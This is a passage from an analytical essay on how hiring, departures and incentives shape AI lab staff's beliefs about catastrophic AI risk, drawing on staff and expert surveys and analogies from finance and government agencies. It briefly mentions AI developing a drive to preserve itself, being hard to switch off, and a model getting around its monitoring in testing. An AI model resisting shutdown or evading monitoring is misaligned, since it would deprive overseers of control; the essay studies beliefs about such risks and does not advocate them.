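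One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The two groups broadly agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed sharply about 2030.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
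| Average share of their own working hours they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% (those with jobs) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
| Median growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by their answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

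Anthropic calculated the growth rates in the last row by putting each person's answers into an economic model. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) points out that this has never happened.

The published findings all concern what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy, and none measures beliefs about risk. In the earlier product T × C, the poll gives evidence about T (whether AI will transform the world) but almost none about C (whether that would end in catastrophe). As a crude illustration, if the two Nobel figures stand in for T, staff would have a higher average risk belief than the public unless their C was less than 43% of the public's (39/91).

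Their C could well be that much lower. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told Wiblin about several large Pew surveys of US adults and AI experts. The public was increasingly apprehensive and feared that people could not control AI, while the experts were far more optimistic. Pew's experts are not a sample of Anthropic's staff, so multiplying a T from one survey by a C from the other would not be valid. But together the two surveys fit the earlier guess that labs appeal most to people who expect AI to matter enormously and to go well.

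The Anthropic poll's closest measure of fear is its question about unemployment. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues could run the same analysis on catastrophe by asking both groups how probable it is and checking whether their answers rise equally fast with expected capability. If they did, the staff's higher expectations of AI would make them more worried than the public. If the probability rose more slowly among staff, something about who joins Anthropic, or what happens to people there, would be making powerful AI seem less dangerous to them.

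### The employees who did not answer

The number of respondents gives a rough idea of the response rate. The headcount estimates for June and late November suggest that Anthropic had about 5,000 employees in August. If it invited all of them, about 27% answered. (If it invited only a sample, the rate was higher and the ranges below are too wide.)

So many employees didn't answer that the true share of Anthropic's staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could be anywhere from 24%, if all the nonrespondents would have said no, to 98%, if they would all have said yes. Neither extreme is believable. If nonrespondents expected such a discovery at the same rate as the American public, 39%, the share for all staff would still be 53%. For the staff share to fall to 39%, only 20% of nonrespondents could expect one, about half the public's rate, even though they work at an AI company.

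The same point can be put in terms of who bothers to reply. If employees who expect the discovery are k times as likely to answer as those who don't, then:

observed odds = k × true odds

A 91% share is odds of about 10 to 1. If believers were three times as likely as other staff to answer the survey, the true odds would be about 3.4 to 1, or 77% of staff. For the true share to match the public's 39%, believers would have to be about sixteen times as likely to answer. Non-response bias could therefore easily have inflated the 91%, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between staff and the public.

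A poll on risk would be much more fragile. Let r be the response rate. The error in the survey's mean is then:

(1 − r) × (mean of those who answer − mean of those who don't)

With a response rate of 27%, the survey's mean would be off by 3.7 points if respondents and non-respondents differed by five points on average. That is several times the total fall calculated for OpenAI under the earlier assumptions. The error cancels out when two years are compared if it is the same in both. But it may change, because employees' willingness to tell their employer that its product could kill everyone probably depends on how the company treated the last person who said so.

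Both samples also have smaller problems. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet. Anthropic weighted their answers to match the adult population but did not weight the staff's answers. If researchers were more likely to reply than salespeople, the staff figures overrepresent researchers' views.

The public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Anthropic excluded these answers from each question's results. If it had counted them, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery would have been only about 31% to 34%. Employees could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". Those with no real opinion therefore had some reason to guess, and people who work among AI researchers are likely to guess yes.

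Morning Consult repeated the poll with 7,613 adults in late September. The median respondent's implied growth rate rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. Public expectations can therefore shift by several points in a month without hiring or departures to explain the change. Staff were polled only once, in August, so the results can't show whether their expectations also changed.

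### Does working there explain the gap?

According to Park, Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have much the same theory of the labour market but different experience of what AI can do. Working at Anthropic clearly gives people unusual experience of AI. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Zhou reports that non-technical staff each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026.

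The title of an article listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*, is a causal claim. It may be true, but comparing staff with the public can't establish it, because people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic. The figure could still be 91% if all staff already held their current opinions when they joined.

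The results give each explanation some support. The staff and the public mostly agree about what AI can do today, whereas we would expect them to disagree if the staff had simply learned something from better tools that the public can't see. They disagree about the next four years, where prior beliefs matter more. However, far more of the staff report very large time savings, which is a difference in present experience. In an appendix to the survey, beliefs about time savings contributed more than anything else to the gap in implied growth. Staff may also have watched successive internal models improve, which could reasonably affect their forecasts without making them think more highly of today's models.

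Anthropic could better separate the explanations by grouping the answers by start date. Kedrosky estimates a median tenure of roughly nine months, which would make about half the respondents fairly new. If people in their first month already expected as much as people in their third year, selection would look like the main cause. If expectations rose steadily with time at the company, experience would look more likely, provided that the sceptics had not quit. The sudden spread of coding tools among non-technical staff would have been an even better test, because salespeople and accountants presumably took their jobs with less interest in how fast AI improves. Polling the same people in August 2025 and May 2026 could have shown whether their forecasts changed as they began to use the tools.

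The comparison group also matters, because Anthropic's employees differ from the average American in education, age and income as well as in where they work. Software engineers of the same age at companies that don't build AI would make a fairer comparison. Anthropic already has data on another intermediate group, the 23,075 people from 146 countries who took a shortened version of the survey on its website in the 48 hours after the survey launched in September. They were interested enough in AI to visit the site, and most presumably don't work at a lab, but they chose to take part, much as job applicants choose to apply.

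### Researchers outside the labs

The best-known surveys that ask about catastrophe cover the whole field of machine learning rather than one company. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, using almost the same questions as in 2016 and 2022. The median respondent put the likelihood of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction at about 5%, according to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

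Another wave in 2024 surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. This does not show that worry doubled in a year, because the 2024 wording also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which respondents to a question about outcomes like extinction might not have included. Measuring a trend would require asking the same question in both years.

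The forecasts of when AI would match human performance changed much more clearly. AI Impacts found that the expected date moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Most of this shift was probably due to researchers changing their minds, as OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Part of it might be due to a change in who was surveyed, since the 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two conferences and the 2023 survey drew on six venues. However, researchers at the four new venues would have to think very differently from the others to shift a forecast by decades.

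The sample is mostly academic, so thousands of people can evidently make large changes to their AI forecasts within fourteen months without working at a frontier lab. If a lab's staff had changed their forecasts over the same period, a study would have to subtract the change among similar people outside to estimate the effect of working there. These forecasts were about timing, however, and a person who expects powerful AI sooner does not necessarily think it more dangerous.

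Alexander uses the 2024 figures to build a strong case against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive or to win favourable regulation. He argues that companies can't have invented the worry if academics with nothing to sell are just as worried. He adds that 72% of the researchers wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

Alexander also says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked at one, or who worked at one and quit. The survey can't support that part, because it has no matching figure for company staff. He is comparing an anonymous poll with the public warnings of company leaders. The former employees he lists, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, are there because they warned the public, so they can't show how often former employees do. If leogao is right about how few people at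 OpenAI take extinction seriously, the typical academic in the 2024 survey may be considerably more worried than the typical OpenAI employee. Asking both groups the same question would show whether that is true.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, ran an early survey that sorted answers by employer. In 2021 he asked about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI two questions about existential risk, and 44 answered. Even spread evenly over just six employers, that would be about seven answers each. If estimates within an employer had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of its average would be nearly eight points, enough to hide any realistic difference between labs. The survey also left out capabilities staff, who make up most of a lab's researchers, and it took place the year Anthropic was founded, before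 nearly all of that company's current employees joined.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) comes closer to the standard in another way, because it surveys its experts repeatedly. It started in June 2025 and had completed three rounds by that November. It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, as a benchmark for the experts' answers. But the first rounds covered AI progress, scientific discovery and AI adoption. A panel like this could track risk beliefs inside the labs if it recruited enough lab staff, asked them about catastrophe and kept them in the panel when they changed jobs.

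### Safety researchers, academics and industry

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares people who do different kinds of work, which the larger surveys mostly do not. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors from one leading conference, and 111 replied, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers.

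The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted AGI sooner than the other respondents did. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The second group was more likely to work on safety and less likely to work in engineering.

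The table gives each group's average agreement with four of Field's statements, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
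| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

These averages probably come from even fewer people than the headline numbers do. Every average for the safety researchers matches a whole number divided by seven, and every industry average matches one divided by fourteen, so it looks as if only seven safety researchers and fourteen industry respondents answered this part. Even so, the safety researchers differ from the industry group by two points, nearly four standard errors, on whether people overstate the risks. Industry and academia differ by 0.3 points, less than one standard error, which could easily be chance.

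The survey supports role sorting, or at least a strong connection between people's work and their beliefs. It gives little evidence that people in industry are less worried than academics. Industry respondents seemed keener on speed, with 36% wanting AGI as fast as possible compared with 23% of academics, but that 36% was only five of fourteen people. "Industry" also includes any company that employs machine learning engineers, so even a large difference could not be attributed to frontier labs.

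The contrast with safety researchers may be somewhat exaggerated. Most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research, and people who win a place on an AI safety fellowship are likely to be more worried than someone whose job is testing a chatbot's medical advice. The overall response rate was also only 10%, so by the non-response formula given earlier, the survey average is off by nine-tenths of any difference between those who replied and those who did not. Researchers who dismiss the subject could easily have ignored the questionnaire.

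Even so, many of those who replied knew little about the arguments. Field asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend, the figure was 33%. The safety researchers knew these ideas better but were less familiar with some of the harder concepts in ordinary machine learning.

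The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety ideas. Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. That would help if the correlation exists because reading the arguments makes people worry. The correlation could also exist because people who already worry have more reason to read the arguments, while people who find the idea ridiculous soon stop reading. A reading list for new engineers might raise the average level of concern at a lab in the first case, but would do almost nothing in the second.

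People can also agree that a danger deserves attention without thinking it likely. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since a person can put the risk at 2%, think that newspapers make it sound like 50%, and still want someone to work on it. A lab therefore can't learn how likely its staff think a catastrophe is by asking them whether safety is important.

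### What people say in private

Interviews can show why people hold their views, which a five-point scale can't. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about AI risk, presenting standard arguments and asking for their reactions. Field transcribed 42 of these conversations, used an AI model to pull out the main objections, and built his nine survey statements from those. Gates also found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophical writing. They might therefore find a worried colleague more persuasive than a philosopher making the same argument.

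In a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier labs. She asked them how they thought AI would affect the world. She also asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics or views on AI, had no idea. They said it was a scary time and there might not be many jobs left. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" in the industry that AI will displace large numbers of workers within the next few years.

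This agrees well with the Anthropic poll, in which staff who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected more unemployment. The researchers Sun describes kept building anyway, and her explanations include optimism, the belief that nobody can stop the technology, and the wish to secure their own future before the jobs disappear. Their expectations are a poor guide to how they will act, as in Coxon's account of Anthropic.

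Sun promised anonymity, which probably made people more candid than they would be in a company poll. But she chose whom to talk to, and they were sometimes friends or acquaintances. She gives no count, and nobody else can check the conversations. Her findings are best treated as a guide to which opinions exist in the labs, because they don't show how common each one is.

A few influential people in AI told Sun that they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One was more worried that "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs, but it would complicate any survey about catastrophe. Someone who holds it could be 90% sure that AI will replace humanity and still put the chance of a catastrophe near zero, because they would welcome the result. A survey should therefore ask how likely specific events are, such as humans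 permanently losing control of governments, and ask separately whether the respondent would mind.

Sun also says that "doomer", a dismissive word for people who fear that AI will end in disaster, has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley. She thinks this affects how many young people go into safety work and how many into capabilities work. If she is right, reputation contributes to both selective entry and role sorting. Technical safety work seems better protected from the stigma, partly because famous researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton have sounded the alarm. The stigma could also distort survey answers. An engineer who privately puts the chance of disaster at 20% may write 5% if they suspect a manager can trace the answer. At a company whose leaders talk openly about extinction, the pressure might run the other way. If the stigma grew over time, a lab's average survey answer would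 fall even if its employees and their private beliefs stayed the same.

Recent reporting suggests that worry has been growing inside the labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios story of November 24, based on more than two dozen sources, which reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. The debate reportedly extends to whether to train new ones at all. "No longer" implies that these employees changed their minds, seemingly in response to particular models. But two dozen people who chose to talk to reporters are a tiny and probably unusual part of two companies with thousands of employees. A person can also think a model is unsafe to release because criminals would use it to break into computers, while putting the risk of human extinction very low.

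### What no public survey has measured

No public survey appears to have asked a frontier lab's staff for a probability of catastrophe and reported the answers by team and length of service. In August, Anthropic asked more than a thousand employees, from every department, for detailed forecasts about 2030, but it did not ask about catastrophe. That question would have shown whether its salespeople are less worried than its researchers. If Anthropic had also recorded seniority, it could have tested Samuel Marks's claim that senior employees are the most concerned.

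Applicants and people who leave are harder to survey. A lab could ask employees about their beliefs in their first week, every year after that, and when they leave. The first-week answers would show whether each year's recruits were less worried than the previous year's. The yearly answers would show how much people who stayed changed their minds, and the exit answers would show whether worried people were leaving faster. Surveying rejected applicants and people who turned down offers would show whether the lab's decisions or the candidates' own had filtered out people with particular beliefs. An outside organisation would have to hold the data, because few new employees will tell their employer that they think it might cause a global catastrophe.

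Companies have reasons to avoid collecting such figures. Regulators and plaintiffs would quote an average of 15% for years, while an average of 1% would embarrass a lab whose executives warn publicly about extinction. Employees could run the survey themselves, as they have organised open letters, but the worried ones would be the most likely to take part. Even a perfect survey would weight every employee's answer equally. To weight answers by influence, someone would also have to find out whose opinions counted in the meetings where the company decided to release a model, which no one has tried to do in a questionnaire on AI risk.

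## Finance: analysts, mortgage bankers and financial advisers

Finance has the kind of records that AI labs lack. People in finance publish forecasts under their own names and invest their own money, and researchers can track both for years. They have used these records to study whether an industry's optimism is sincere. A few studies also help to show whether that optimism depends on which people do the work or develops as they do it.

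### Analysts who fall silent

A securities analyst at a brokerage studies companies, forecasts their profits and advises clients to buy, hold or sell the shares. In the database that Hong and Kubik (2003) used for *Analyzing the Analysts*, the average analyst followed about nine companies a year and had not followed roughly a quarter of them the year before. Analysts therefore have plenty of chances to start covering shares they like and quietly drop the others.

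McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found that analysts tended to start covering a share when their information about it was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable, so an analyst's last report on a company rarely contained the bad news. The data covered 523 analysts at 129 brokerages and 3,774 companies, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business press release *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Return on equity, which is profit as a share of what shareholders have put in, fitted this pattern. It was highest for companies the analysts had newly added, followed by those they already covered, those they dropped and those none of them covered.

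Suppose five analysts rate a share at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where negative numbers are unfavourable. Their average rating is 0. If the two analysts with negative views say nothing, the published average is 1, although every published rating is sincere and nobody has changed their mind. The published ratings also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 compared with 1.4 for all five.

Now bad news leads all five to lower their ratings by one point. The analyst who was at 0 is now at −1 and stops publishing too. The two who still publish are at 0 and 1, so the published average has fallen by half a point to 0.5, while the true average has fallen by a full point. In the earlier composition formula, the change of mind is −1 and the third analyst's silence adds 0.5. Departures could weaken a lab's response to alarming evidence in the same way.

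Investors could correct for analysts' silence, at least roughly, if they knew it meant disapproval. But an analyst who follows nine companies is silent about thousands, mostly for lack of time. Similarly, most engineers who don't work at a frontier lab never considered working at one. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) tries to infer what analysts expect from which companies they choose to cover, on the premise that analysts with limited time strongly prefer companies that perform better. A lab's job offers might be informative in the same way, if anyone knew who had turned them down.

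McNichols suggested several reasons why analysts might avoid bad news, none of which requires them to lie. Spotting a winner helps an analyst's reputation. Recommending a share can also bring the brokerage more commission than warning against it, because any investor might buy the share but few own it and could sell. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with a company's managers, who supply information and might hire the brokerage's investment bankers. When analysts did report bad news, they were slower to do so, with a median of 98 days between upgrades and 127 between downgrades. McNichols also speculated that some analysts warn big fund managers by telephone. If so, only favoured clients hear the pessimism, much as researchers at AI labs told Jasmine Sun things off the record that they would not publish.

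Between 1995 and 2001, only 4% of recommendations on established shares were "underperform" or "sell", according to *Affiliated Mutual Funds and Analyst Optimism*. Either selective coverage or dishonesty could produce that figure. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing analysts' recommendations with the profit forecasts they issue at the same time. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants to push small investors into buying has more reason to inflate the recommendation, because small investors act on recommendations and ignore forecasts. Hong and Kubik report that when an earlier study asked roughly 30 investment professionals which explanation they believed, they favoured conflicts of interest over both selective coverage and ordinary errors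 of judgement. The sample was small, although the respondents presumably knew some analysts.

### Better careers for optimists

Selective coverage changes which opinions get published, while hiring and promotion can change who gets to publish them. Hong and Kubik's records covered 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000 and linked each forecast to the person who made it.

Hong and Kubik ranked each company's analysts every year by how far their forecasts missed the actual profit, then averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They measured optimism separately, as the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. Then they checked whether the analyst moved into or out of the ten most prestigious brokerages the following year. Those ten employed about 23% of analysts and tended to pay far more than the rest.

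Accuracy helped analysts' careers. The least accurate tenth of analysts at prestigious brokerages were about 62% more likely than others to move down to a lesser one. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious brokerage and 38% less likely to move down. In an ordinary year only 2.7% of experienced analysts at lesser brokerages moved up, so a 90% increase would raise that to about 5%. The most pessimistic tenth did slightly worse than others, but the difference could be due to chance.

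Hong and Kubik also looked at analysts whose own brokerage had recently taken some of the companies they covered public. Accuracy seemed to matter less to these analysts' careers and optimism more, although this evidence is weaker. Accuracy also did less to protect analysts from moving down during the share boom of the late 1990s than it had before.

Merrill Lynch's replacement of Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget became the standard example. According to the financial press, Cohen valued technology companies with traditional models and could not accept their managers' projections. He left, and the bank hired Blodget, a former business reporter who was happy to accept them. If that account is right, Merrill's published view of technology shares became more optimistic without either man changing his mind.

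Such a career system moves sincere optimists into influential jobs and gives everyone else a reason to sound optimistic. If the most optimistic tenth of analysts at lesser brokerages are 1.9 times as likely as their colleagues to move up, they will make up about 17% of those who do. Repeated over several years, this would make the average forecast, weighted by influence, more optimistic even if nobody exaggerated. Researchers can't tell from career records how much of the optimism was sincere, because analysts who exaggerate can file the same forecasts as sincere ones.

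Hong and Kubik asked why every analyst doesn't pretend to be optimistic. Some may have a conscience, and others may lack the skill, since an analyst has to support a high forecast with a long report built on a convincing business model. Sincere optimists have an advantage on both counts, so an employer who rewards only the appearance of optimism may end up with many analysts who believe their own forecasts.

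The study also found a mild version of role sorting. Brokerages were about 20% more likely to take analysts with poor records off the most closely watched companies than other analysts. Optimists seemed a little more likely to keep those assignments, but that estimate was too imprecise to rely on. An earlier paper by Hong, Kubik and Solomon had found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after making forecasts far from the consensus, and that they made fewer such forecasts. So the risk of disagreeing fell mostly on people at the start of their careers, who seem to have disagreed less because of it.

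An AI lab might reward the opposite view. One possible explanation for Samuel Marks's claim about senior staff is that promotion at Anthropic favours worried people. If so, the same two effects apply in reverse, and some junior staff have a reason to sound more frightened than they are.

### Mortgage bankers and their own houses

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tests the popular belief that, before the financial crisis, bankers knew a housing crash was coming and sold mortgage investments anyway. It looks at the bankers' personal finances, because what people do with their own money can differ from what they say for their employer. Bankers who expected a crash should at least have been careful with their own homes.

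Cheng and colleagues studied people who worked in *securitisation*, in which banks bundle loans and sell investors the right to the repayments. They drew 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the industry's main conference in January 2006 and used public records to trace every home these managers had owned since 2000. They did the same for two groups with no special knowledge of housing: 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers of similar age, in similar places, who did not practise property law.

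The managers did not sell early. From 2004 to 2006 they sold homes at about the same rate as the other groups, and they bought more. In 2005 the managers made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was clear, but the gap with the lawyers could have been due to chance. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York.

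All three groups would have done better between 2000 and 2010 if they had kept the homes they started with. Trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Among the managers, those at firms that issued mortgage investments did 6 percentage points worse than those at firms that bought them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers knew their product was bad, since the people who made it should have been the first to notice its flaws.

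The managers may have had reasons to buy homes other than expecting prices to rise. Their average recorded income rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts, so they may have had more to spend. But people who saw a crash coming would have expected to lose their bonuses in it, and the homes the managers bought were no cheaper relative to their incomes than those the other groups bought. The managers also sold homes they had bought in the boom unusually fast in 2007 and 2008, and the extra sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers might have been betting against housing elsewhere. They also note that the managers were not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases are weak evidence of what they thought about the riskiest loans. The study also does not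 prove that the managers should have known better, since a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble too.

In a 2012 draft of their article, Cheng, Raina and Xiong reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers had. The lawyers also knew a lot about housing but did not package mortgages for a living, so the result could mean that outsiders with relevant knowledge judged the housing market better than insiders. The published version leaves out this comparison, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

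The study is good evidence that most of these managers were sincerely wrong, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish between the possible reasons. People who believed that house prices only go up may have been more likely to choose mortgage finance, firms may have preferred to hire them, and doubters may have left as the boom went on. Or the managers may have started with ordinary opinions and acquired worse ones at work, from colleagues, bonuses or making the same sales pitch every day, as people in experiments on self-persuasion sometimes come to believe what they argue.

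Even the sellers' poor results could arise either because optimists prefer selling or because the work makes people more optimistic. The property records go back to 2000, so a researcher who knew when each manager entered the business could compare that manager's purchases before and after. Larger bonuses would make the comparison harder to interpret, but it would at least follow the same people.

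Mortgage finance in 2005 therefore looks much more like Kovarik's imagined company than like Anthropic as Jacob Coxon described it.

### Advisers who followed their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) followed the same Canadian financial advisers in and out of the job. It found that advisers typically invested their own money just as they told their clients to, and did equally badly, although critics often accuse advisers of recommending expensive investment funds because the funds pay them commission.

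The 2018 working-paper version by Linnainmaa and colleagues uses two firms' records from 1999 to 2013, covering nearly half a million clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. Clients and advisers both bought funds that had recently done well, and both paid fees of about 2.4% a year. They put almost nothing into index funds, which cheaply track the whole market. After costs, both groups earned about three percentage points a year less than comparable passive investments. The advisers would have done better by copying their clients, because the funds they bought only for themselves performed even worse.

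More than 400 advisers in the sample stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They went on buying expensive, actively managed funds with good recent results, which suggests they hadn't bought such funds just to persuade clients that the funds were good. Their average fees fell slightly, but only because they moved some money into bond funds, which are cheaper. Compared with other funds of the same type, theirs were as expensive as before.

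This rules out most pretence but not a change of mind, since an adviser whom the job had convinced that expensive funds are worth the money could easily still believe it in retirement. To test for a change of mind, it is more useful to look at how people invested before they became advisers, which the working paper reports for those who had first been clients of one of the firms. Their habits barely changed when they started advising. On a scale where 100 is the fund with the best return over the previous year, the funds they bought averaged about 67 before they became advisers and about 64 afterwards. If the firms had taught them to chase past returns, the number should have risen.

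Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that firms may select advisers who favour active management but do not appear to shape their beliefs. The average client bought funds at about 60 on the same scale, so future advisers already favoured recent winners somewhat more than other clients did, which is roughly what we would expect from selective entry. But some future advisers may already have worked at the firm in other jobs. Others may have been following an adviser's recommendations, so their early portfolios might reflect someone else's beliefs.

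Index funds' share of purchases barely differed between groups. They made up 1.2% of what advisers bought, 1.5% of what clients bought and 1.5% of the Canadian fund market, though advisers influence that market, so it isn't a completely independent benchmark. People in an occupation can share a costly belief that the occupation neither selected for nor taught, if nearly everyone outside holds it too. Explaining why a lab's engineers seem unworried likewise requires first finding out how worried other engineers are.

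The advisers in the study worked more like franchisees than employees, and the firms did little to select them beyond checking their licences. Whether advisers stayed in business depended on their clients. Those with more than a hundred clients had a 98.9% chance of staying in business each year, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. Advisers who bought expensive and poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than others. Clients were therefore not driving out advisers who held the mistaken belief, and may have been rewarding them.

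Each adviser also influenced about 150 portfolios on average. When an adviser died, retired or left the industry and a client passed to someone new, the client's purchases soon began to match the new adviser's. Before the switch, 1% of the client's purchases coincided with the future adviser's, and afterwards the figure rose more than fourfold. Replacing one adviser could therefore change how a large group of people invested.

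Better incentives also do little to correct advisers who are sincerely mistaken. Several governments have banned commissions or required advisers to put their clients' interests first, but an adviser who already buys the same funds for themselves would give the same advice under either rule. Similarly, some of Carlsmith's readers wanted safety staff at Anthropic to hold no equity. That would help if money distorts people's judgement, but not if the company hired people who sincerely think its models are safe.

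Incentives can still influence advice through hiring. A firm that profits from expensive advice doesn't need to corrupt anyone if it can hire people who already believe in expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility for other settings, but note that it doesn't explain their own sample, where firms barely screened. Kovarik makes a similar argument about AI companies.

Financial advisers who commit misconduct often stay at their firm or move to another in the industry, according to Linnainmaa and colleagues' summary of work by Egan, Matvos and Seru. When one firm dismisses an adviser and another hires them, the first firm's record improves but the industry's does not. Similarly, a researcher's move between AI labs leaves the industry's average belief unchanged. If the firms willing to hire dismissed advisers are also more tolerant of misconduct, dismissals will widen the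 gap between strict and lax firms.

### Feedback and records

Financial beliefs are eventually tested against results, because companies publish their profits, borrowers default, and everyone can see when a house sells for less than it cost. American house prices in twenty large cities fell by over 30% between 2006 and 2011, which showed that they could fall everywhere at once. Brokerages promoted optimists, but they also demoted analysts who were badly wrong, which limited how much optimism could help an analyst's career.

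The correction can be slow, may arrive only after the damage, and fails if people can't recognise the feedback. The Canadian advisers kept losing three percentage points a year without noticing that their strategy was the cause, presumably because their funds still made money in good years and they seldom compared the funds with an index.

AI companies may get almost no feedback on their beliefs about catastrophe until it is too late to use it. Suppose one engineer puts the risk over the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and both spread it evenly over the years. The first would see about a 95% chance of five years without a catastrophe, and the second a 99.5% chance. If those five years passed without one, an observer who had thought the two engineers equally likely to be right would be only 51% confident in the second. If the danger comes mainly from future, more powerful systems,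 as many worried people think, quiet years before those systems exist would be even weaker evidence. A lab that selected for the wrong belief could therefore keep it for a long time.

Personal investments would also be a poor test of what lab employees think about AI risk. Someone who expects a housing crash can profit by selling a house, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. An engineer who keeps their company shares may expect the company to succeed, or may think money will be worthless after a catastrophe and so plan only for a good outcome. Retirement savings might be slightly more informative, though many young people save little for reasons unrelated to AI.

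An analyst also gives up much less by leaving. Analysts who dislike a share can stop covering it and keep their job, salary and colleagues. An engineer who thinks the whole enterprise is dangerous has to change teams or resign, and may lose a fortune in equity. Selection on belief could therefore be weaker in labs than in analysts' coverage, because more people who disagree will stay. But the engineer may also have a stronger reason to leave, because the danger could affect everyone they know, while the analyst doubts only one company out of nine.

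The biggest practical difference from finance is that no database records individuals' beliefs about AI risk, and private answers to a staff survey would not create one. Hong and Kubik could ask whether optimists got better jobs because they had a database of each analyst's forecasts, with dates and the name of the employer. Labs could still start by having employees record individual forecasts before each launch, on questions that events will settle within a year or two, such as whether a new model will get around its monitoring in testing, or whether outside testers will find a serious flaw after release. A lab could then find out whether its most accurate forecasters were the worried ones, and whether it had promoted them.

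## Government agencies: who chooses to regulate and who leaves

Many people join a government agency because they care about what it does, which makes agencies a closer match for AI labs than brokerages are. An environmentalist is more likely to apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) than to the office that oversees surface mining. Agencies also change leaders at known dates. When a president from the other party takes office, officials may have to work against the policies they joined to promote, although their own views and pay haven't changed. Researchers can then check who leaves. Changes at AI labs are rarely so easy to isolate. OpenAI, for instance, more than doubled in size in the same year that it lost much of its safety staff.

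Two models, one from economics and one from political science, help to explain who joins an agency and who stays.

### Why both extremes may apply

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, considers officials who make decisions about clients, such as patients, welfare applicants or taxpayers. The officials' pay hardly depends on how well they decide, so their effort depends a great deal on how they feel about clients.

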